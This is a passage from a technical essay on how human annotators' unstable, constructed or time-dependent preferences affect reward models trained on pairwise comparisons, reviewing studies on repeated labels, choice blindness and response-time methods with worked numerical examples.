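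The ranking can also differ from the one that average utility would give. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B in a quick judgment, but B is worth 5 more than A after reflection. If 70% of the labels are quick and there is no other noise, A wins 70% of the comparisons, yet B is better on average by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. This calculation assumes that the two judgments share a scale and that each should count in proportion to how often it occurs, which a developer might not accept. Even so, a high reward score doesn't imply a high average value.

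Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them slightly prefer not to see information about grants for low-income students, while a minority needs it badly. Comparisons record only which answer each person preferred, so the majority's mild preference outweighs the minority's strong one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking still matches average utility despite hidden context if the resulting variation is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Ordinary random noise can meet these conditions, but a reversal during deliberation usually won't, because extra time lowers the value of a polished but inaccurate response and raises the value of a plain but accurate one. Siththaranjan and colleagues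 also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. This limit applies to methods that use only the comparisons, so recording how long each choice took could help.

As a remedy, they propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. One version uses a normal curve with its own mean and variance for each response, much like Thurstone's model without the assumption of equal variances. They tested it on Anthropic's data, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The model had no information about which instruction applied to which label. A measure of how much of the variation in scores the text could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.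 The drop indicated that something outside the text was affecting the labels.

They then made the scores more cautious by ranking each response by the low end of its score distribution. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. Another version of their model, using cautious scoring, did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

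The same method might flag responses whose appeal changes during deliberation, because differences between quick and slow labels would widen the distribution of their scores. The developer would still need to find the cause of a wide distribution. Cautious scoring would be a poor remedy here because, if quick and slow labels were equally common, it would penalise a response that improves on reflection as heavily as one that gets worse.

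## Whether there is a settled preference to record

In the models so far, an annotator always has something stable, such as the value they place on clarity or accuracy, even when their preference changes. But some labels may not reflect anything stable. An annotator may form a preference only because someone asked for one, or may pick a response without any opinion about the two. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, but this has several possible causes, and few studies can separate them.

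### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. Following earlier work by John Payne and others, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options to report. One sign of this is that people who choose A over B may still give B the higher score on a numerical scale. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who read a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The annotator may have seen the reply as balanced one time and evasive the other.

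A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no underlying opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their earlier answers. Many of them seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator could also lack an opinion when scoring a chatbot that replies to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. One annotator scored that exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

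A person's preference can change during a single deliberation while their standards stay the same. For example, they might favour a friendly answer until they reach a false claim in its last paragraph, and they would probably change their mind in the same way if they started again. The act of choosing might also alter a preference. An annotator could pick a terse answer almost at random and then favour terse answers because they remember choosing one. In that case, the label was accurate enough when they gave it, and their preference changed afterwards.

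Constructed preferences are compatible with decision field theory. The political scientist John Zaller proposed in 1992 that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from the ones that come to mind. Attention plays a similar role in the earlier example of the clear answer A and the accurate answer B. That annotator builds a new preference every time, but thinks about clarity with probability 0.7 at each step. A's average valence is therefore always 0.5, and the chance of choosing A by a given deadline is stable. If new instructions lower that probability of thinking about clarity to 0.5, A's average valence becomes 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and the annotator will usually choose B, although their values have not changed. Constructed preferences therefore cause the most trouble for a reward model when something irrelevant, such as wording, affects what comes to mind.

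### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two existing datasets. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies during conversations, and some scored the same exchange more than once. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) created the second, *PluriHarms*, by having 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They wanted borderline cases, so they aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm. Both analyses use scores for single items, so they provide only indirect evidence about choices between two responses.

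Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Neither percentage is easy to interpret. A robustness check on PRISM, with the same similarity threshold but 43,933 pairs, gives a rate of 54.9%, so the true rate in that dataset is unclear. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought people should rate the two prompts differently in four of them. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator gave a clearly higher rating to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues considered more harmful. The three pairs they judged equivalent are better evidence. Scores within these pairs differed by more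 than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

The PRISM data also contained 44 cases in which the same person had given scores at least 15 points apart to an identical prompt and response from the same model. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
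| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about Kanye West | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as a misread reply | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 |

These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the analysis left out every repeat with similar scores. The categories also depend on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They decided that nobody could about greetings and thanks, and classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. The match between content and category therefore follows largely from how they classified the cases, though they present it as support for their scheme. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable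 constructed preference can produce identical scores.

The repeats may not have been exact, either. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, the response and the model, but they describe PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations. A rater could therefore reasonably score "You're welcome" lower after bad advice than after good advice.

### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

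Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or 11.3%, although Ghafouri and colleagues report 18.6%. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50. The verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported figure seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

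Their measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across prompts drawn at random. But Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from benign to harmful. An annotator who rates a routine privacy question 5 and a request for help with stalking 95 would have high variance within that theme, although both ratings are sensible.

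The less consistent half also gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive verdicts. This inference is weak if the consistency measure partly reflects how sharply people distinguish mild prompts from severe ones. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Repeated choices between two options

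Few preference datasets allow a direct test of whether people's preferences are settled, because hardly anyone judges the same pair twice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that over 99.9% of the combinations of prompt and model pair occurred only once in data from Arena, the public voting site.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, so they had a reason to care which was better. They favoured the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). With so few cases, the difference between the rates could be chance, and 17 out of 29 is hard to distinguish from coin flips. Some of the mismatches may also have been changes to "about the same", which the scale included,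 rather than reversals. The team still considered slight preferences too inconsistent to use and built its reward model from the strong ones.

A much larger study of moral choices, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of the scenarios came up twice in every session. The experimenters shuffled the order of the patients' features and which side each patient appeared on, to stop participants recognising the repeated scenarios. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check.

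On average, participants changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Longer response times were associated with less consistent answers. A random utility model would predict more changes on close pairs, since noise is more likely to reverse a small difference in utility.

Another result fits that model less well. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate choice model to each participant's answers in each session, and found that two sessions agreed less the further apart they were. If participants had fixed utilities and fresh noise each time, the time between sessions would not affect how much the sessions agreed. At least some of the change therefore seems to have lasted beyond the moment of choice. However, the study used a list of eight features, which is very different from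 two pages of text, and most participants who started it did not complete three sessions.

Some judgments about AI responses are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality because it involves fewer competing considerations.

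A changed answer can also be an improvement. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated only moderately with their own earlier ones but at 0.678 with each other, whereas the initial correlations between annotators had been low. They may have come to understand the task in the same way. But scores changed most where the first disagreement had been largest, which would also happen if some of the first scores had been careless mistakes.

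### Weak preferences and systematic effects

A defender of the logit rule can accept that annotators construct preferences. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it as a reward gap of about 1.1. The remaining variation averages out over enough labels, whether it comes from mood, attention or the annotator's last task.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they object that a random utility model doesn't distinguish such a preference from a non-attitude, or from variation caused by wording and order. Of these two problems, non-attitudes seem less serious for a reward model, since random guesses tend to cancel out.

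Wording is a bigger problem because its effects may not average out. Suppose annotators choose A 90% of the time under one set of instructions and 60% of the time under another. If a developer used both equally, A would win 75% of the time. The fitted gap would be 2.2 with only the first set and 0.4 with only the second. As with a fixed mix of quick and slow labels, collecting more labels would not correct either estimate.

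The evidence that wording has such effects is mixed. For two of the three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms, the two versions had almost the same average rating (48.2 and 49.3 in one pair, 6.2 for both versions in the other). Individual annotators often scored the versions differently, but the differences cancelled out, as the defender of the logit rule would expect. Only the third pair, about tampering with a nuclear reactor, had clearly different averages, 79.6 and 64.7. One of these prompts mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, so annotators could reasonably have thought the first was more dangerous.

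The order of the responses is easier to deal with, because developers can randomise which one appears first. In the dataset behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Individual annotators may still have favoured one position, but if so, their leanings balanced out.

### The case for inattention

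Some of these inconsistencies may be due to carelessness instead. An annotator who scores a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may have been clicking through as quickly as possible. Carelessness and the lack of an opinion produce the same scores, so any of the 25 non-attitudes in PRISM could be a lapse of attention. The cause matters because better pay and quality checks might make a careless annotator more reliable but can't give anyone an opinion about a greeting.

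Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies depend on the content. They give no figures for the first claim, but in the kidney study, too, some people who had passed every attention check changed their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues' results support the second claim. Scores differed by more than 30 points for 5% of annotators on a pair of questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, and for 22% and 24% on the two technical pairs. Annotators who clicked at random would have been about equally inconsistent on all three pairs.

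These findings rule out the simplest version of the inattention explanation, that a few people ignore the task entirely, but they don't rule out partial attention. Someone who reads quickly will handle an easy question well and make more mistakes on a technical one, and two attention checks per session can't show that a participant concentrated on all 60 comparisons. Inattention probably explains a good share of the extreme cases. It is a less convincing explanation for changes on close pairs, where even a careful person has little reason to favour either side.

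### When annotators don't notice a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used deception to test how well people keep track of their own choices. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's dataset. After some of the choices, Wu asked participants to justify their choice on a new page that displayed the selected response. On four trials per participant, the page instead displayed the rejected response under a heading that called it the participant's choice.

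Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen a reply that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the page showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness", and earlier studies had found it with photographs of faces and moral opinions.

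Wu treats the result as a challenge to the assumption that annotators have stable preferences. But participants chose only once, before the swap. To notice the swap, they had to remember which text they had picked, with no second response on the page for comparison. A person can have a stable preference for one of two short texts and still forget its wording a moment later, especially after reading many similar pairs.

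The justifications support the same conclusion. In 69 of the 200 trials (34.5%), participants gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, even though they were looking at the other one. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match to either response. Only 42 (21%) drew on the swapped text, and participants could praise something in a response while having preferred the other one. Some participants also noticed the swap without saying so at the time, as nine who had never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

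The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on written justifications. Developers such as NVIDIA require them as a check on quality, but some of Wu's participants wrote plausible reasons for a choice they had not made. Testing whether the choices were stable would have required showing participants both responses again and asking them to choose a second time, which the paper lists as future work.

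### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing some of the labels. With random reversals, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses fell by half. For a model with 86 million parameters, this happened when 16.3% of the labels were reversed, and for one with 2 billion, when 32.6% were. Accuracy on test pairs with unchanged labels fell much more slowly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of training labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

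This is roughly what the logit rule predicts. If A truly wins 80% of comparisons, reversing 22% of the labels at random lowers its share to 67%. A stays ahead, but the gap halves from 1.39 to 0.69. Random instability distorts the strength of a preference long before it changes the order, and a developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss this distortion.

Wu then reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than reversing those with the largest. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from its uncorrupted version in the first case and 23% in the second. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. This can't be the whole explanation, because a reversed label on a pair with a large gap is surprising, and the logit loss responds most strongly to surprising labels.

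If the result holds for larger models, it is worrying, because annotators are probably least consistent on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, while annotators with no preference would guess and get only about half of them wrong. The experiment is closer to a case where annotators share a habit that leads them to the wrong answer whenever two responses are hard to tell apart.

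### Whether choosing changes what people prefer

Choice blindness experiments also give some evidence that choosing can alter a preference. Wu cites one study in which people who had accepted a swapped face favoured that face in later choices, and another in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. Wu did not test whether the same happens with AI responses.

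Swapping choices avoids a problem with a simpler design, in which people rate several items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. In that design, the chosen item's rating can rise and the rejected item's can fall even if choosing has no effect on liking. Suppose someone's true liking is 65 for A and 55 for B, but through noise they first rate both at 60. They will probably choose A, because they like it more, and their second ratings will average 65 and 55, so a 10-point gap appears without any change in liking. A fair test needs a control group that gives both sets of ratings before choosing. The choice can't cause any gap that appears in that group, so only the extra gap in the main group counts as an effect of choosing.

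If an experimenter secretly swaps the face a person chose for the other one in the pair, a later preference for that other face can't simply reflect what the person liked all along. But an analysis that includes only people who missed the swap may select those who barely had a preference to begin with. Participants may also repeat the false choice to appear consistent, without liking the face any more than before.

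Repeated deliberation might change preferences too. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have thought it over and decided what was important, or they may have tired of weighing eight features and found a shortcut. A developer can't tell which from the choices alone, but would presumably want to keep the first kind of change and discard the second.

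In Anthropic's interface, the conversation continued from whichever reply the worker picked. If choosing does alter preferences, an almost random first choice could make the worker favour the same style for the rest of the conversation. Repeated labels would also look too stable, because some annotators would be agreeing with their earlier choice instead of judging the responses afresh.

### What repeated labels can reveal about deliberation

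Having the same person label a pair more than once can show that a single label doesn't reliably predict what they would choose on another day. Varying the time between labels can also help identify the cause of disagreement. Momentary noise should lower agreement as much after an hour as after a week, provided annotators don't remember their first answer, whereas a lasting change in preference should lower it more as time passes.

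But each label records only where a deliberation ended. In the earlier example, an annotator considers style before accuracy, and chooses A 94% of the time at step 10 but only 16% of the time at step 45. If they judge the pair twice and stop at step 10 both times, their labels match 0.94² + 0.06² = 89% of the time. They look consistent, although they would usually have chosen B with more time. If they stop at step 45 both times, the labels match 73% of the time, so the slower and better-informed choices look less reliable. If they stop once at each step, the labels match only 20% of the time.

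An annotator whose preference reverses during every deliberation can still give the same label each time a comparison is repeated, as long as they always stop at about the same point. Low agreement between repeats could come from a reversal, the lack of any real preference, a careless reading or a change of mind between sessions. If developers also knew how long each choice took, they could at least check whether the mismatched labels had very different response times.

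## What response times reveal that the choice does not

If an annotator's drift is constant, response times help separate strong preferences from weak ones. Choices alone do this badly when nearly everyone picks the same response. But annotators may also choose quickly because they are careless or because the text is short, and the methods that use response times mostly assume that neither happens. In the one test on real comparisons between AI responses, recorded times were no more useful than a random order.

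### Why a quick choice suggests a strong preference

In the drift-diffusion model, a larger drift carries the preference state to a threshold sooner. With a threshold of 1, the earlier formula for the average decision time, (b/v) · tanh(bv), gives:

| Drift towards A | Chooses A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 69% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

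Choices are more informative about weak preferences, and response times are more informative about strong ones. When the drift doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, A's share rises by 9 points and the response time hardly changes. When the drift rises from 2 to 3, A's share is nearly constant but the response time falls by almost a third. With 100 labels each for a pair with drift 2 and a pair with drift 3, the average times would differ by about four standard errors and the choice shares by only about one.

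*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips look identical, but a customer who hesitates before skipping was probably closer to buying.

A single response time is much weaker evidence. Echenique and colleagues note that, for one annotator and one pair, the choice and the time are independent if drift and threshold are fixed. Quick choices are therefore no more likely than slow ones to favour the better response, and the time provides information only about the size of the drift.

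Their formula for the distribution of times also shows how much we can learn from one label. Suppose a pair's drift is either 0.4 or 2, and the threshold is 1. A choice after 0.25 units of time multiplies the odds that the drift is 2 by about 2.2, and even an instant choice would multiply them by only 3.5. A choice after 2 units divides them by 13. Slow choices can be stronger evidence than fast ones because noise can quickly carry a weak preference to the threshold, but it rarely keeps someone with a strong preference undecided for long.

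### Other reasons for speed

An annotator with a drift of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5 takes 0.25 units of time on average, as does one with a drift of 4 and a threshold of 1. The first picks the better response 60% of the time and the second almost always does, so repeated choices would tell them apart, but a single label from each would not.

With many labels for the same pair, choices and times together can separate drift from threshold. If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is v/b. Half the log odds of choosing A is bv. The product of these two values is v², which does not depend on the threshold. For the hurried annotator, the values are 0.8 and 0.2, so v² is 0.16 and v is 0.4.

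Carelessness is harder to correct if it follows a pattern. Random clicks favour neither response, so enough of them would show that the annotator had no preference. But an annotator who always immediately clicks the longer response is quick and consistent, like someone with a very strong preference.

Short responses also produce quick choices, because recorded response times include reading time. Two one-line answers take only a few seconds to read, so the recorded time can be short even if the annotator can barely choose between them.

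### What times reveal without a drift-diffusion model

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) study what response times reveal under weaker assumptions. They point out that choice frequencies can't show which of two options has the higher utility without an assumption about the noise. Suppose x's momentary advantage over y is +1 on 60% of occasions and −5 on the other 40%. Then x is chosen 60% of the time, but its average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so y has the higher utility. The logit rule excludes such cases by assuming that the noise in the utility difference is symmetric.

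Response times can replace that assumption if people choose faster when the momentary advantage is larger. In the example, the choices of y would come first, which would warn us not to trust the majority for x. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a condition that they describe as a weaker version of first-order stochastic dominance. In plain terms, the data reveal a preference for x if, at every time, the choices of x made so far are at least as many as the choices of y. If p is x's overall share, and F(x, t) and F(y, t) are the fractions of each option's choices made by time t, the condition is:

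p · F(x, t) ≥ (1 − p) · F(y, t) for every t

Suppose x wins 60 to 40 overall, but in the first five seconds people choose x only 10 times and y 25 times. The condition fails, so the majority does not reveal a preference for x. The data do not reveal a preference for y either, because y is behind by the end.

Ordinary stochastic dominance is a stricter condition. It requires that, at every point in time, the share of x's choices already made be at least as large as the share of y's. Suppose that within five seconds people had chosen x 20 times and y 15 times, which were 33% of all x choices and 38% of all y choices. The stricter condition would fail, but the weaker one would hold at that point.

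If larger advantages produce quicker choices, the choices made by a given time are those where the chosen option's advantage exceeded some size d. The condition therefore implies that, for every d, x is at least as likely as y to be ahead by more than d. The average advantage of x is x's probability of being ahead by more than d minus y's, added up over all values of d, so it can't be negative.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that standard random utility and drift-diffusion models necessarily satisfy the condition. With one fixed drift and a neutral start, x would win about 60% of choices at every stage, so it should have won about 21 of the first 35, not 10. Chance alone would almost never produce so large a shortfall, so the pattern must come from something else, such as an initial lean towards y, a mixture of people with different tastes, or a preference that changed during deliberation.

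Response times reveal more under stronger assumptions. If the noise is symmetric, they can reveal preferences between options that nobody compared directly. For example, if A and B both beat C, the times can indicate which beat it by more, and therefore which of the two is preferred. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the times can predict choice probabilities for new pairs.

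However, the condition can hold even when more thought would reverse the preference. In the earlier example, an annotator considers style and then accuracy. With a threshold of 1, the annotator chooses A 86% of the time, usually early. A leads at every moment, so the condition holds, but with a threshold of 3 the annotator usually chooses B. The annotator chooses A early because style came first, so the speed of the choice no longer indicates the size of the advantage.

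### Using times to train a reward model

The method in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* divides the average choice for each pair by the average decision time, which gives v/b. It then fits a linear function of the options' features to these ratios. If everyone has the same threshold b, dividing by it leaves the ranking unchanged.

The method was designed for a bandit problem in which a system decides which pairs to show a person and tries to find the best option within a limited total response time. In simulations based on three real-world datasets, the system identified the best option more reliably when it used response times as well as choices. The method assumes that the time a person needs to take in the options is constant and known, but it still performed well in tests where this time was unknown.

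Most pairs in a typical preference dataset have only one label, so averages for individual pairs are of little use. Sawarni and colleagues instead train a second model to predict each pair's average decision time. The simplest way to use its predictions is to choose a reward gap r so that r times the predicted time matches the choice, again counted as +1 or −1. But if the predicted time is 20% too long, the estimated gap will be 17% too small.

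They therefore use a loss that is less sensitive to such errors:

loss = (Y − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)²

Y is the choice, T is the recorded time and t is the predicted time. r₀ is a rough first estimate of the gap, which can come from an ordinary logit reward model, and r is the final estimate. When r₀ and r are equal, t cancels out and only the recorded time matters.

Suppose the true gap is 2, the predicted time is 20% too long, and the rough estimate of the gap is 1.8 (10% too small). Averaged over many labels, the new loss gives a gap of 1.97, while the simple method gives 1.67. The remaining error is roughly the product of the two original errors, so it is small when both are moderate.

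Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear reward functions, the error of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, while the error of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. This matches the table above, where choices stop distinguishing strong preferences long before response times do. Their method also beat choice-only training in experiments with synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images. They assume that everyone shares the same reward function. They note that researchers often treat the time needed to take in an image as constant, but that the time needed to read a text may depend on the text.

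### Comparing times within one annotator

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, among similar comparisons by the same annotator, quicker choices tend to reflect stronger preferences, so it avoids an exact formula for response times. The method sorts comparisons into groups and ranks those in each group from quickest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to score the chosen response above the rejected one, with larger gaps for the quicker choices in each group. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary logit loss.

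They first tested the method on simulated choices in which groups of annotators worked at different speeds. When a drift-diffusion model generated the data, the method predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for the logit rule. The correlation between true and estimated gap sizes rose from 0.50 to 0.56. When they ranked all the times together instead of within groups, accuracy fell to 69.9%. Treating times from different annotators as comparable can therefore make predictions less accurate than the logit rule's.

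They then used real comparisons between language-model responses from MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators and four labels for each pair. They ranked each annotator's comparisons by response time, two at a time, within bands of similar text length. As controls, they ranked comparisons at random or by other signs of strength. The table gives scores on RewardBench 2, a later version of the reward-model test described earlier, averaged over 30 training runs:

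| Information about strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (logit rule) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Annotator's own rating, slight or clear | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both did worse than ignoring strength. On held-out comparisons from MultiPref itself, response times scored 72.4%, a random order 72.2%, and the logit rule 70.9%. Because the random order scored about as well as response times, the small gain over the logit rule came from training on rankings, not from the times.

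The ranking method can use information about preference strength, since agreement among annotators improved the score by 3 points. The problem is more likely to be the recorded times. MultiPref annotators also rated the strength of their preference, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justified their answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this extra work hid the time spent choosing. Someone with a clear preference might even take longer overall because they have more to write. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can't expect a better reward model just from adding the total time recorded by an annotation interface, though decision times may still be useful for text.

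### Average preferences from anonymous annotators

Echenique and colleagues try to recover annotators' average preference when annotators may disagree and it is not known who made which choice. When tastes differ, using choices alone favours responses with high win rates (their Borda count), which may not be the ones people value most on average.

In the earlier group, 40% of annotators have a drift of 1 towards A and 60% have a drift of 0.2 towards B, so the average drift is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 towards A. But if everyone has a threshold of 5, B wins 53% of comparisons, because the choices do not show that A's supporters care more. Response times reveal this difference, since A's supporters decide much sooner than B's.

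The method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on the response time, then averages the results. With a threshold of 1, the weights are:

| Response time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

Echenique and colleagues prove that, when the threshold is known, the expected value of this average equals the true average drift for any mixture of preferences, even if each annotator supplies only one label.

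Researchers can also estimate an unknown threshold from how rare very quick choices are. Over a very short time, drift hardly moves the preference state, so only a large burst of noise can take it to a threshold. A more distant threshold requires a larger burst, which makes very quick choices rarer.

In simulations, the error of the new method kept falling as the data grew, while the logit rule's error levelled off. A test with real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The task was to recover the average weights on money and delay after the participants' identities were removed. A score of 1 meant the estimated weights had exactly the right ratio. With 5,000 choices, the new method scored about 0.998, while the logit rule levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994.

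The improvement is small in absolute terms because the logit rule was already close. The target was also imperfect because it was the average of participants' separate logit estimates, which are larger for more cautious people even when their preferences are the same. The result is still encouraging, but choosing between two payments requires very little reading.

### Reading time and interruptions

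Annotators may spend most of their time on a pair of AI responses reading them. At the earlier rate of a third of a second per word, two 200-word responses take about 100 seconds longer to read than two 50-word responses. If an annotator then needs 10 seconds to choose between the short responses and 4 seconds to choose between the long ones, the faster choice suggests a stronger preference between the long responses, but the total times suggest the opposite.

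Even a constant reading time would make differences between strong preferences harder to detect. When response times include no reading, drifts of 2 and 3 produce ratios of average choice to average time of 2 and 3. Adding 5 units of reading to every response time lowers the ratios to 0.176 and 0.187, so a 50% larger drift raises the ratio by only 6%.

Echenique and colleagues provide an estimator that corrects for a fixed delay of unknown length, but leave varying delays to future work. For language-model responses, they suggest adding a term for response length to the drift. This seems doubtful as a correction for reading time, because the added term speeds up choices of one response and slows choices of the other. Longer text should delay the choice whichever response the annotator prefers.

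Grouping pairs by length helps, but the groups would have to be narrow. A pair totaling 440 words would take about 27 seconds longer to read than one totaling 360, so putting both in the same group could easily hide a few seconds of hesitation. Developers also cannot simply subtract a reading time estimated from length, because annotators often leave part of the text unread. Someone who finds an obvious error may stop reading at once, so reading time also partly reflects the strength of the preference.

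A better interface could record when an annotator reached the end of each response and when they made their choice, before asking any further questions. It could also hide the choice buttons until the annotator had finished reading. But many people would decide while reading, so the time between the buttons appearing and the click would exclude most of their deliberation.

Interruptions affect the methods differently. If 100 labels average 30 seconds each, a ten-minute phone call during one of them adds 6 seconds to the average and lowers the ratio of choice to time by 17%. In Kaufmann and colleagues' method, the interrupted comparison drops to the bottom of its group, however long the call was. Echenique and colleagues' method gives very slow choices almost no weight, so it effectively discards the interrupted label. Logging when the annotator leaves the browser window would catch some interruptions.

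Quick clicks cause larger errors in a method that gives fast choices large weights. Suppose the threshold is fixed at 1 and the average drift is 0.28 towards A, but 5% of annotators choose B after 0.1 units of time because they always click the longer response. Each of their choices has a weight of 9, so together they move the estimate by 0.45 towards B. The estimated average becomes 0.18 towards B, although 95% of annotators followed the model. A developer could discard choices made faster than anyone could read the responses, but this would not catch people who wait before clicking.

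Echenique and colleagues say that standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times, so developers can't apply these methods to most existing data. MultiPref is an exception, but its times include time spent on the extra questions. Recording response times in future datasets would take very little effort, and separate times for reading, choosing and justifying would be more useful than a single total.

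### When annotators have different thresholds

Response times can correct a ranking that is wrong because annotators took more care over some comparisons than others, but they can also introduce errors into a correct ranking. In the earlier example, annotators rushed the comparison of A with B and took more care comparing C with B, so the logit rule wrongly ranked C above A. The ratio of choice to time gives A a score of 0.8 and C a score of 0.3, which restores the correct order.

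Now suppose that they hurry over C instead:

| Comparison | True advantage (v) | Threshold (b) | Logit gap (2bv) | Choice-to-time ratio (v/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C against B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The logit rule correctly ranks A first, while the ratio ranks C first. When annotators hurry, the logit rule underestimates their preferences, but a method that assumes a shared threshold overestimates them because the choices were quick.

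With many labels for each pair, a developer could combine the log odds with the ratio, as in the calculation above, and recover the true advantages. Echenique and colleagues show that when there is only one label for each annotator and no other information, their estimate of the threshold converges to the lowest threshold in the group, because the least cautious people make most of the very quick choices. They expect only a small error if the thresholds are close together, which would not be the case for annotators who range from hurried to careful.

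### When a preference changes direction

The drift-diffusion methods assume that each annotator's drift stays constant during a comparison. They can correct the strength of a preference, and Echenique and colleagues' method can overturn a majority when annotators feel differently about a pair. But they don't represent an annotator who leans towards A and then comes to prefer B.

Consider again a pair for which 70% of the labels are quick and favour A 65% of the time, while 30% are slow and favour A only 20% of the time. The logit rule gives A a lead of 0.06. Suppose the quick choices take 0.5 units of time, the slow ones take 2 and the developer assumes a threshold of 1. The weights in Echenique and colleagues' method are then about 1 and 0.004, so the estimated average drift is

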